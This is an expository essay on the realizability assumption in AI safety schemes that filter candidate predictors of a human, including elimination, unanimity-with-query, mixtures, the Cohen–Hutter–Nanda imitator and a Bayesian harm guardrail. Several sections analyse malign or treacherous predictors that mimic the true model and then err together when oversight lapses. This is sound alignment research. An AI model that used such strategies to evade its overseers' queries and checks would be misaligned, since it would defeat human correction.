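# When no candidate is faithful: the realizability assumption in schemes that eliminate or mix predictors

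## Candidate pools, elimination rules and the assumption that one member is faithful

A system that imitates a trusted source, usually a person, can either ask the person a question (a query), which takes the person's time, or predict the person's answer. Several proposals in AI safety make the prediction from a candidate pool, which is a set of predictors, some good and some bad. The system does not know which are good, so it compares their predictions with the person's answers to its queries. An elimination scheme permanently removes candidates whose predictions conflict with the person's answers. A mixture scheme keeps every candidate but weights each by its past accuracy.

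The mathematics comes from online learning, the branch of learning theory in which questions arrive one at a time. It guarantees either a fixed limit on the number of wrong answers, or no wrong answers at all in return for a limited number of queries. These guarantees depend on the assumption that at least one candidate in the pool would answer every question that comes up as the trusted source would, within a stated tolerance. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability, and a candidate that satisfies it is a faithful predictor. The case in which no candidate matches the process that produces the answers is called misspecification.

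### One human answer a day

In Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a prediction algorithm that answers 100,000 questions a day on behalf of a person who has time to answer only one of them. The day goes well if all 100,000 predictions are acceptably good, and badly otherwise. The distribution of questions stays the same from day to day, but a solution has to work even when the algorithm's errors are adversarial, meaning that they fall wherever they do the most harm. The problem is to choose which question the person should answer each day so that as few days as possible go badly.

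Christiano measures predictions by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to the answer that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/8 gives three bits, and 1 gives zero. He assumes that one predictor, which he calls GoodEnough, makes acceptably good predictions, and that any predictor whose expected log loss over a day is within one bit of GoodEnough's also does. He also assumes that the total log loss of the system's own algorithm, Predict, never exceeds GoodEnough's by more than 10 bits, whatever data Predict trains on.

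The day's query must be chosen well, because a random choice can reveal very little. On a bad day Predict trails GoodEnough by at least one bit, but that whole bit may come from a single question out of 100,000. A random query would then uncover, on average, only a hundred-thousandth of a bit, and the allowance of ten bits would last for a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Jessica Taylor, who worked on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a simpler version in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*. Of n predictors of how a human would answer, one is good and the rest "may be arbitrarily evil", but nobody knows which is the good one. Taylor treats evil predictors as a real possibility, not only a device for worst-case proofs. A powerful enough predictor might give weight to hypotheses in which its observations come from a simulation,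 and whoever runs the simulation could choose what to show it next.

Christiano's approach searches for questions on which the predictors disagree and puts those to the human. Taylor objects that an evil predictor can deliberately disagree with the good one on some "weird" question, which the search will then find and put to the human, with bad results. Taylor proposes a refinement in which the system answers each question as it arrives, before seeing the next, instead of searching for questions. If the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly, the system asks the human, outputs the human's answer and rescores the predictors. If they agree, it outputs the consensus. A bad predictor can still wait for a suitable question to come up naturally, but it can no longer make one up, and a question that would have come up anyway is unlikely to be dangerous to ask.

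The drawback is that the predictors may disagree when there is no time to wait for a human. Taylor's partial solution is to guess which questions will come up and settle the contested ones early, using a search too weak to find questions that a hostile predictor has crafted.

### How good the good candidate has to be

Christiano and Taylor both put one good predictor in the picture, but "good" can mean several things, and the guarantees differ accordingly.

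In the strictest sense, defined by Shalev-Shwartz (2012) in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, realizability means that some fixed member of the pool generates every true answer. A candidate that errs once in a million questions does not qualify. The blog post *Binomial Weighting* notes that one obviously cannot hope for this in general.

A looser definition allows the faithful candidate small errors. In Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a learner consults 100 experts, each of which gives a probability for the human's answer, and one of which is good. If the predictions of all the experts that have done well so far are within ε of one another, the learner outputs one of them, which must then be within ε of the good expert's. If the good expert can be off by τ, the output can be off by τ + ε. When the source's answers are numbers, the system must also tolerate every error of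 up to τ, or it may remove the faithful candidate. A query is then guaranteed to remove a candidate only when two candidates' answers differ by more than 2τ. Candidates that differ by less than that can stay in the pool indefinitely.

Christiano's GoodEnough is faithful in another sense. He is happy to make strong assumptions about it, "short of assuming that it can predict the human perfectly". It is judged by the sum of its log losses, so no single answer disqualifies it. This suits a source whose answers vary, since a person may answer the same question differently on two days and no candidate can match a coin toss exactly. But log loss is not the easiest of these standards to meet. If every question is a toss-up and a candidate puts the chance of "yes" at 51 per cent instead of 50, that is an excellent match by most tolerances. Yet at 100,000 questions a day, the candidate loses about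 29 bits a day more than a perfectly calibrated predictor would, far outside the one bit within which Christiano assumes a predictor is adequate.

A learner needs more queries when the source's answers vary. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, calculate how many for the simplest example, a single question whose answer is "heads" with some unknown probability. One query would be enough if the source reported the probability itself, but if it reports only heads or tails, the learner needs 185 queries by their formula to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

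### Majority vote with elimination

The proofs are easiest to follow for exact matches. Suppose the pool has N members, each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the system sees the source's answer after every prediction, whether or not it requested it. The halving rule then works as follows.

1. Collect the answers of all the surviving candidates.
2. Output the answer that the majority gives, breaking ties in any way.
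3. Compare with the source's answer, and remove every candidate that gave the other one.

A cruder rule would follow any one survivor instead of the majority. Each mistake then removes at least the candidate that the system followed, and Shalev-Shwartz shows that the system makes at most N−1 mistakes. The majority vote does far better, because a wrong majority takes at least half of the pool out with it. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, set out the proof in three steps:

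- After M mistakes, at most N/2^M candidates survive, since each mistake at least halves their number.
- *The faithful member enters here.* It never conflicts with the source, so the rule never removes it, and at least one candidate always survives.
- Hence 1 ≤ N/2^M, which rearranges to M ≤ log₂ N.

A pool of 1,024 candidates thus allows at most 10 mistakes, against 1,023 for the cruder rule, no matter how many questions follow or who picks them. The pool can even be infinite if its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is roughly the longest run of questions on which an opponent can contradict every prediction and still leave some candidate consistent with the answers. The argument for infinite pools also depends on one member being faithful.

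No proof could do without the middle step. Shalev-Shwartz recounts an example due to the information theorist Thomas Cover, in which the pool has only two candidates, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. An opponent waits for the system's prediction and then declares the opposite to be true. Any deterministic rule is therefore wrong on every round, while the better candidate is wrong at most half of the time. Neither candidate is faithful, and without a faithful candidate no deterministic rule can guarantee a limit on its mistakes.

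### Unanimity or a query

Halving limits how many mistakes the system makes, but it gives no control over when they happen, and *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a post on what learning theory offers to AI safety, points out that one of them may fall on a pivotal decision. Halving also needs the source's answer on every round, which Christiano's busy human cannot supply. Li and colleagues devised their framework for learners that may not err at all but may decline to predict. They named it KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Declining to output a prediction is abstention, and in KWIK an abstention triggers a query. For a finite pool and a source that never slips, their simplest rule is this:

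1. Collect the answers of all the surviving candidates.
2. If the answers are all the same, output that answer and do not query.
3. If any two differ, abstain, query the source, and remove every candidate that conflicts with its answer.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain the rule in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to tell sun from cloud. If a KWIK learner's pool held one candidate for tank type and another for brightness, the two would agree on every training photograph. They would disagree on the first bright photograph of an American tank, and the learner would then stop and ask for its label.

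Only one of the guarantee's two parts requires a faithful predictor. The other, the limit of N−1 queries, holds for any pool of N candidates. The system queries only when two remaining candidates give different answers. At most one of those answers can be right, so every query removes at least one candidate. After N−1 queries, at most one candidate is left, so there can be no further disagreement to trigger a query.

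Unlike the limit on queries, the accuracy of the output depends on having a faithful member among the candidates. That member never conflicts with the source, so it is never eliminated, and any answer the survivors agree on must be its answer and therefore the source's. Without a faithful member, the survivors can agree on a wrong answer. Li and colleagues note in their definition that the limit on queries should hold even if the target lies outside the class, although outputs "need not be accurate in this case". A system that has stopped making queries may therefore have found the faithful candidate, or it may just have run out of candidates that disagree, and the number of queries does not distinguish the two cases.

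Even with a faithful member, the wish never to err is costly. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, give the example of a pool in which each candidate answers "yes" to one question of its own and "no" to all the others. Allowed a single mistake, a learner simply answers "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows which candidate is right. If it may not err at all, it has to query nearly every question that exists, because any new question might be the special one. In between there is a trade. For a pool of 1,024, their bounds come to 1,023 queries with no mistakes, about 45 queries if the learner may make one mistake, 22 if it may make three, and none at all with ten mistakes, at which point the rule has turned back into halving. (In their model the learner finds out about its mistakes, because the true answer comes out on every round.)

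The other difficulty is the size of the pool. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n patrons, including one instigator, whose presence starts a fight, and one peacemaker, whose presence prevents it. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner makes at most 89 queries, far fewer than the 1,024 possible groups of drinkers. This pool is manageable, but according to Arbital, it is hard to show that a KWIK learner exists for anything much richer than small finite sets and linear functions. The example also shows how easily a pool can lack a faithful member, since none of the 90 pairs describes the bar correctly if two patrons start fights.

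### The weighted mixture

A mixture scheme removes nobody. Each candidate gives a probability to every possible answer, and the system proceeds like this:

1. Give every candidate a starting weight, for instance 1/N each.
2. Predict with the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities.
3. When the source's answer is known, multiply each candidate's weight by the probability that it gave to that answer, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

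Under Bayesian updating, if two candidates start with equal weight and give the true answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mixture gives it a probability of 0.6, and the weights move to 0.75 and 0.25. A candidate's weight falls to zero only if it gave the true answer probability zero.

The usual measure of such a scheme is regret, its total loss minus that of the best single candidate in hindsight. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Online Learning and Convex Optimization*, introduces regret to his students as an attempt to relax realizability. With equal starting weights, the mixture's regret in log loss never exceeds log₂ N bits, which for 1,024 candidates is the ten bits of Christiano's problem. This bound is agnostic, meaning that it requires no faithful member and holds relative to the best candidate in the pool, however bad that candidate is. The faithful member matters later, when someone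 wants to conclude that the predictions are good and not merely close to the best available. GoodEnough plays this role in Christiano's problem. The ten-bit bound makes Predict nearly as good as GoodEnough, but concluding that Predict is acceptable also requires the premise that GoodEnough is acceptable.

### An example with eight candidates

When no candidate is faithful, halving with full feedback is only mildly affected. Each wrong majority vote still removes at least half of the pool, so a pool of eight can shrink to four, two, one and then none. After at most four mistakes, either the errors have stopped or no candidates remain to vote. The unanimity rule is affected more because it receives the correct answer only when it requests it.

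Suppose a human reviewer sorts incoming requests into four classes (allow, warn, refer and refuse) and eight candidates imitate the reviewer. Over 1,000 requests, candidate 1 errs once, on the third request, and each of the others errs more often. Candidate 1 is very accurate by ordinary standards, but that one error means it is not faithful.

| Request | Reviewer's answer | Answers of the surviving candidates | Effect of the rule | Still in the pool |
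|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | 1 to 4: allow; 5 to 8: warn | query; 5 to 8 go | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | refuse | 1, 2, 3: refuse; 4: refer | query; 4 goes | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | refer | 1: refuse; 2 and 3: refer | query; 1 goes | 2, 3 |

After three requests the best candidate has left for good. What follows depends on the others.

**The pool empties.** Suppose that in the third row candidate 2 instead answers "warn" and candidate 3 answers "refuse". The survivors disagree, so the system queries the reviewer, who answers "refer". That matches none of the candidates, and the system eliminates all three. This is the benign failure because it is visible. Li and colleagues build it into their rule as a check, since an empty pool proves that the target was never in it. The check cannot work if the reviewer can answer only yes or no. Two candidates that disagree cannot then both be wrong, so every query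 leaves at least one candidate and the pool never empties under this rule.

**Worse candidates survive.** Suppose the table is unchanged and that, over the remaining 997 requests, candidate 2 errs 40 times and candidate 3 errs 60 times, never on the same request. Candidate 1, which the rule eliminated for one mistake, would have made no further errors. The first error by candidate 2 or 3 produces a disagreement and a query. If candidate 3 errs first, it is eliminated, and candidate 2 is left with no other candidate to contradict it. All 40 of its errors then go out as the system's answers. The rule has made four queries in total, within its limit of seven.

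**The survivors agree on a wrong answer.** Suppose instead that on the fourth request candidates 2 and 3 both answer "allow" where the reviewer would have refused. Because they agree, the system allows the request without querying the reviewer or eliminating a candidate, and it will do the same each time the request recurs. Only a disagreement from candidate 1, which would have answered "refuse", could have triggered a query, but candidate 1 was eliminated at request 3. The same thing would happen in the parable of the tanks if the pool held only variants of the brightness rule. A bright photograph of an American tank would be classified as Soviet, with no sign of uncertainty.

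This last outcome is the worst of the three, and it occurs because the unanimity rule saves the reviewer's time by treating agreement as a sign of truth. Agreement is a sign of truth only if at least one candidate in the pool would have disagreed with a wrong answer. Under halving, the reviewer's answer to request 4 would have been revealed anyway, and both survivors would have been eliminated.

A faithful member matters even more when some candidates are adversarial, meaning that they may choose when to err so as to do the most harm. Under the unanimity rule, while a faithful member remains, an adversarial candidate that errs can only cause a query, which then gets it removed. Without a faithful member, an adversarial candidate can answer every question correctly until it is the only one left, or until only it and a copy of itself remain, and then err on whichever request matters most.

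The rule of Li and colleagues can eliminate even a perfectly faithful candidate, because it assumes noise-free answers. If the reviewer misclassifies request 3 through inattention, that candidate is removed. Taylor's scheme is less strict, since it scores predictors instead of removing them at their first error. But it consults only those "that have scored well in the past", so a good predictor whose score has fallen too low has no more influence than one that has been removed.

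A mixture would have kept candidate 1. Suppose that each candidate gives its favored answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. After its one error, candidate 1 has 1/97 of the weight of candidate 2. On request 4 the mixture still gives "allow" a probability of at least 94 per cent, so a system that acts on confident predictions makes the same mistake as before. But if the reviewer's answer to request 4 is then revealed, the two candidates have equal weight again, and after one more error by candidate 2, candidate 1, the better of the two, is well ahead. Weighted voting can therefore restore the influence of a candidate that elimination would have removed permanently, provided that somebody looks at the answers.

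### When the pool is out of sight

Christiano gives a figure for the case in which the system can see its pool. If Predict keeps an explicit distribution over hypotheses, and at least a thousandth of them are competitive with GoodEnough, standard techniques lead to at most 1,000 bad days. Each day, the human answers the question on which the hypotheses are most divided. Arbital states the result without proof, but the reasoning is short for yes-or-no answers and exact matches. If the system outputs the majority answer to each question, then on a bad day it gets some question wrong, and the good hypotheses, at least a thousandth of the original pool, all give the other answer. The minority on the day's most divided question is therefore at least that large. Whichever way the human answers that question, at least a thousandth of the original pool is eliminated. That can happen at most 999 times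 before only the good hypotheses remain.

The good hypotheses matter to this argument for two reasons. They are never eliminated, as in halving, and they guarantee that on a bad day the hypotheses disagree about some question. Without them, the hypotheses may all agree on the question that makes the day bad, and the search for the most contentious question will select a different one.

A thousand bad days is almost three years, but Christiano doubts that anyone can guarantee fewer in the worst case. He conjectures a lower bound equal to the smaller of the number of questions per day and 2^R, where R is the number of bits by which Predict may trail GoodEnough. Here R is ten, so 2^R is 1,024, which he rounds to 1,000. The hard case is a set of equally probable models, each of which makes exactly one idiosyncratic prediction, much like the pool of Sayedi and colleagues. If one of the models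 is right, the system gets that model's special question wrong every day until it happens to query it, and each query tests only one model. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes the same obstacle for hypotheses that match a correct one except on a single input. Each question removes at most one of them, and a pool of computer programs would be full of such near-copies.

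Christiano would be satisfied with 2 to the power of R, or with any bound that does not grow with the number of questions, because in a harder version of the problem a question can lead to sub-questions. For example, a person who wants to know how many 100-bit primes there are might first ask how many begin with a 0 and how many with a 1, then split each of those questions in the same way. This creates one prediction problem for every string of up to 100 bits, roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all, and an error in even the smallest sub-question can affect the final answer. A limit on bad days that was proportional to the number of questions would therefore be useless.

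All of this assumes that the system can inspect the pool, but Christiano's title refers to opaque predictors. A general prediction algorithm takes in data and outputs probabilities. It may behave as if it were weighing many hypotheses, but it does not list them, so the system cannot count a majority, check for unanimity or find the question that divides them most. The system could instead use Predict to generate questions that Predict will answer poorly, but a high log loss is not enough to identify them. It may reflect a bad prediction, or a human answer that nobody, including GoodEnough, could have foreseen. The system would need to know the gap between Predict and GoodEnough, and Christiano sees no clear way to use Predict to estimate that gap or to pick a question on which it is large. He considered the standard notions that guide active learning, the study of how a learner should choose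 its own queries, and none of them seemed to work in the worst case. He allows that the problem may be "thoroughly impossible", or solvable only under some additional assumption.

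## The view that the pool can be made large enough to contain a faithful predictor

The example with eight candidates went wrong because none of them matched the reviewer on every request. The most direct remedy is to add candidates until one does. In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on research plans at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor doubts that this can work for a system that has to predict the whole world. The actual universe will not be among the system's hypotheses, "since your hypotheses need to fit in your head". The computer is part of the universe, so a complete model of the universe would have to contain the computer and the model running on it.

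A person is much smaller to model than the whole world. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post about a paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen points out that "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling". In imitation learning, the demonstrator is the trusted source. A model of the person need not include the computer, so a large enough pool could in principle contain an exact one. Cohen thinks that even modeling the whole world would not be a serious problem in theory. As long as the computer's inner workings stay isolated from the outside world, a model of everything outside the computer makes the same predictions as a model of everything.

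*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) shows how large the pool can be. Its candidates are policies, rules that give a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far. The pool can hold every computer program that computes a policy within a set time limit. It is then infinite, but one can still list its members and give each a starting weight proportional to 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the program's length in bits. If any program on the list describes the person, the pool contains a faithful predictor.

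The paper's Assumption 1 is that the pool contains the demonstrator's policy. Every policy in the pool starts with positive weight, so the demonstrator's policy does too. A faithful model must match the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly, but it need not predict each action, so a person who varies between two habits can still have a faithful model. The paper leaves approximate matches for later work. Taylor's talk suggests a related condition, a "grain of truth", under which the system's prior gives every hypothesis at least 1/k of the weight that the correct prior would give it. If the correct prior puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the system's prior must give that hypothesis a weight of at least 1/k.

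### Acting on the lowest plausible probability

Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assume that the environment restarts, as it would for a self-driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and his co-authors want a guarantee for a program that has only one car. Their imitator takes the following steps each time it has to act.

1. Weight each policy by its prior weight times the probabilities that it gave to the demonstrator's actions at past queries.
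2. Rank the policies by weight. Keep a policy in the "top set" if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it.
4. Those probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, query the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the top set holds two policies. One turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other turns each way with probability 0.5. The imitator then turns left with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.3, and queries with probability 0.2. It updates its weights as a mixture scheme does, but it acts only to the extent that the policies in the top set agree.

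The threshold α determines how many candidate policies influence the imitator. A small α includes policies with very little weight, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it query more often. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below p, the prior weight of the true policy. Because the true policy is unknown, the programmers have to estimate p.

The paper tests the scheme on a fictional travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible agents. The pool contains all of them, so realizability holds by construction. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. With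 α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the human about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. About 12,300 of those steps require a recommendation, so the human handled roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations.

### What the theorems promise

The paper proves that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/p. For the travel agent, the chance that it ever drops out is below one in 180 million. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger says that a group of deceptive models with more prior weight than the true one could mimic it perfectly until it dropped out, and then all err together. Cohen answers that a low enough α rules this out.

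While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. The imitator therefore gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, whatever the other candidates predict, and the safety argument depends on this. If the true policy is missing from the pool, every policy in the top set may give 5 per cent to such an action, and then the imitator will too.

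Queries add a little to the probability of each action, because the demonstrator may choose it when asked. With a query probability of q, the total for any action is at most 1 + q times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. Over thousands of steps these factors could multiply into a very large number, so the guarantee also depends on queries becoming rare. The paper shows that if one cubes the query probability at each step and adds up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

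s = A × (24/p + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. Queries need not stop altogether. A query probability of 1/√t at step t would give a finite total, although the queries would go on forever.

The main theorem combines these results. Take any event that could happen within t steps, and let b be its probability if the demonstrator did all the acting. The probability that the event happens under the imitator, while the true policy stays in the top set, is at most about

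t²s / (log(t²s / 27b))³,

leaving out a smaller correction to the logarithm. The theorem requires that an action has the same effects whoever chose it. As b goes to zero, so does the bound, which means that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The bound falls slowly, however, since making b a million times smaller adds only about 14 to the logarithm.

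This is still a new kind of guarantee. Earlier guarantees limit the imitator's average loss, assuming that no single loss exceeds some maximum. But people keep devastating events very rare, and a rise in their probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

The numbers are much too large to be of practical use. In the travel agency s comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, for an imitator that in fact made fewer than 500 queries on average. The theorem proves that imitation is possible without restarts, and says little about how many queries a real system would make. Cohen and colleagues are frank about the other weaknesses, which are the need for a good α and the need for a pool that includes the truth. They call realizability infeasible in many contexts, since "there will always be mismatch" between a computational model and a real person. They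 hope that the imitator will still avoid bad events if the best approximation in the pool does, but they do not prove it. (Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, presses the objection that no realistic hypothesis is right about everything.)

### The price of a larger pool

The effect of enlarging the pool depends on how the system uses it. With 2²⁰ candidates, halving makes at most 20 mistakes, while the unanimity rule may need 1,048,575 queries. Doubling the pool raises the limit on mistakes by one and roughly doubles the number of queries that may be needed.

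When candidates have unequal prior weights, 1/p replaces the number of candidates. The error bound grows with the logarithm of 1/p for a full mixture, and with 1/p itself for a predictor that always follows the heaviest candidate. The bounds in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* are worse than either. They contain both 1/p and 1/α³, and α has to be smaller than p, so in effect they grow with the fourth power of 1/p. If p is 2⁻²⁰, that fourth power is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴. The paper calls this a weakness and leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

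Christiano argues in the discussion of Cohen's post that a cleverer proof could not get below 1/p in the worst case. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses about the human, one of which is correct, and the system faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic.

- On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all N−1 bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and only the correct hypothesis objects.
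- On each of the other decisions, the correct hypothesis and all but one of the bad ones recommend the right action. The remaining bad hypothesis claims that this action would be catastrophic.

On every decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. The system cannot tell whether it is the one honest hypothesis or a false alarm, so it has to query the human each time. That makes N queries, and since each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/N, the number of queries is of order 1/p. Cohen notes that the decisions are not exactly alike, because earlier queries will have eliminated some of the bad hypotheses, but he accepts the conclusion and adds that the bound he proved is worse.

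For a person, 1/p may be extremely large. Christiano guesses that a correct model has a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which means its description is at least a hundred trillion bits long. A query count of order 1/p would then have about 30 trillion digits.

Cohen considers the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, because hypotheses seldom fail one at a time. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the models that outweigh the true one to have predicted some other text. As long as that continues, each observation at least halves the number of such models, and the number of observations needed to eliminate them grows with the logarithm of 1/p. The paper makes a similar point about training the imitator on a run of demonstrator actions before it acts. If half of the models confidently predict one action and half another, a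 single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model.

Christiano grants that progress may be logarithmic for a while, but he does not expect this to last if some candidates are adversarial, because a competent adversary errs too rarely for ordinary observations to expose it. He also wants the favorable case worked out as a theorem, since everything would rely on that step. Cohen agrees, but he suspects that the only way to formalize it may be to write his informal argument in symbols and call it "Assumption 2".

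### Outvoting a bounded amount of bad weight

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposes in the same thread to treat harmless errors differently from adversarial ones. Most candidates in a huge pool are merely wrong, and if the system can tolerate their mistakes, it needs to guard only against the adversarial candidates, which Kosoy calls malign. The proposal requires the designers to know two numbers.

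- **δ** is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The system discards every hypothesis with less weight than this before it starts.
- **ε** is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all the malign hypotheses.

Kosoy also assumes that a predictor whose hypotheses are all benign is safe, and that querying never makes a safe course of action unsafe. For brevity, the human's answers here are 0 or 1 and every hypothesis is deterministic. For each question, the system adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and does the same for those that predict 1.

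1. If one answer has no support, or trails the other by more than ε, output the other.
2. Otherwise, query the human and remove every hypothesis that gave the wrong answer.

A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses cannot have produced it alone. The same answer would still be ahead without them, so the system gives the answer that an entirely benign pool would have given.

While the surviving weight is much greater than ε, a query happens only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so it removes about half of the surviving weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the surviving weight is down to around ε. Only about ε/δ hypotheses can then remain, because each weighs at least δ, and each later query removes at least one of them. The total number of queries is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

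In a pool of 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses, of which 1,024 are malign, ε is 2⁻¹⁰ and δ is 2⁻²⁰. The rule then needs about a thousand queries, while unanimity might need a million. In Christiano's example, the rule saves no queries if all the bad hypotheses are malign, because ε is then almost 1 and ε/δ is N−1.

This example shows what the true hypothesis contributes. The true hypothesis has weight 0.1, four benign but imperfect hypotheses have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and two malign ones have 0.1 each. ε is 0.25 and δ is 0.1. The human answers 1 to each of three questions. Two benign hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.4 answer 0 to the first question, the other two benign hypotheses answer 0 to the second, and both malign ones answer 0 to the third.

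| Question | With the true hypothesis | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 for 0, 0.6 for 1: query | 0.4 for 0, 0.5 for 1: query |
| 2 | 0.3 for 0, 0.3 for 1: query | 0.3 for 0, 0.2 for 1: query |
| 3 | 0.2 for 0, 0.1 for 1: query | 0.2 for 0, none for 1: output 0 |

The test of whether one side leads by more than ε still works after the true hypothesis is gone, because the malign hypotheses together weigh at most ε and can't produce such a lead alone. The limit on queries also still holds, as it does under the unanimity rule. But the system can also output an answer when another answer has no support at all, and this rule fails. After ordinary mistakes have eliminated all the benign hypotheses, the two malign ones agree, and the system outputs their answer without a query. The true hypothesis would have prevented this by supporting a different answer.

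### Whether ε/δ could be as large as 2¹⁰⁰

Christiano accepts that Kosoy's rule settles the number of queries for a deterministic human. If the human's answers vary, malign hypotheses can go undetected by shifting probabilities only slightly, and he expects the number to rise to about (ε/δ)². His main worry is the size of ε/δ itself, because he sees a "significant probability" that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ queries.

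Under a prior that favors short programs, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's weight. Christiano supposes that a good model of a person takes a trillion bits. It would not surprise him if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. That difference alone would give the treacherous model 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one. One query could remove a single treacherous model, but adding useless bits to it yields about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are all still simpler than the intended model.

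Cohen answers that the honest model is probably the shorter one. A treacherous model has to work out what the human would do and also decide when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter, as a model in its own right, than the whole. Christiano replies that part of a program can be longer than the program itself, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Humans are compressible, so the shortest model of a person would probably take this form, and the honest simulation of the person would then be longer than the program containing it. Cohen concedes the general point but still thinks the simplest model is most likely honest. If it is, a system could just use that model, and he regards his own scheme as a precaution in case he is wrong.

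Christiano also doubts that malign hypotheses would spread out their errors in the way that uses up the most queries. Some moments are better than others for doing harm, and if many hypotheses err at the same moment, one query removes them all. Spreading out would help the malign hypotheses as a group, but each would have to choose a worse moment. This seems to Christiano like a mistake that competent hypotheses would avoid, because it is bad to choose a moment when the system is almost sure to query. If the system can make a billion queries and faces two billion such hypotheses, some of the two billion best opportunities for harm must have at least an even chance of escaping a query.

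Neither Christiano nor Cohen calculates the ratio for any actual prior. Christiano's point about compression shows that the honest model need not be the shortest, but not that the gap is 100 bits, and he says he feels "much more agnostic" than Cohen. The number of queries grows exponentially with the gap. A 10-bit gap would require about a thousand queries, which a person could answer, but a 100-bit gap would make the scheme useless.

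Kosoy hoped to shrink the ratio by choosing a better prior. Malign hypotheses may have short descriptions partly because a simulated world can single out exactly the data that the system receives, whereas a faithful physical theory needs extra bits to locate them. Kosoy's proposed prior reduces the bits needed for such locating rules in every hypothesis, so the simulation loses its advantage. Christiano finds the approach frightening, because an attacker can exploit any gap that the designers leave in the prior. He also points out that an efficient learner tends to run a single best hypothesis, and that keeping all the others that Kosoy's rule needs could multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ.

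### A guardrail that needs the true theory

A more recent proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), relies on the same assumption. It describes a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The candidates are theories of how the world produces the data, and the guardrail judges an action by a theory that is both plausible and cautious. If the plausible theories put the risk of an action at 1, 2 and 30 per cent, the guardrail uses the 30 per cent. The real risk cannot be higher than that as long as the true theory is among the plausible ones.

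The paper proves two versions, both of which require a prior weight above zero on the true theory. In the first, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two theories are identical. The weight of the true theory then tends to 1 as data accumulate. After some finite number of observations, the true risk never exceeds the risk predicted by the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not give that number, so an operator could not use it to tell when the bound had started to hold.

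The second version allows the data to depend on past events, as they do when an agent acts on the world. It uses the same top set as the imitation paper and takes the highest probability of harm within it. Besides giving the true theory a positive prior weight, the operator must set the threshold α below that weight multiplied by the failure probability they will accept. For a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and a 1 per cent chance of failure, α must be below about 10⁻⁸. The guarantee then holds at every step from the start, so the operator does not have to wait for enough data. But to set α, the operator has to know a lower limit on the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified.

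A small α makes the guardrail very cautious, as an experiment in the paper shows. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that kills the agent and ends the episode. The pool holds all 1,024 possible reward rules with equal weight, including the true one. Each value of α was tested over 10,000 episodes. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. The theorem's guarantee applies here only when α is at most 1/1,024, where the guardrail is very cautious.

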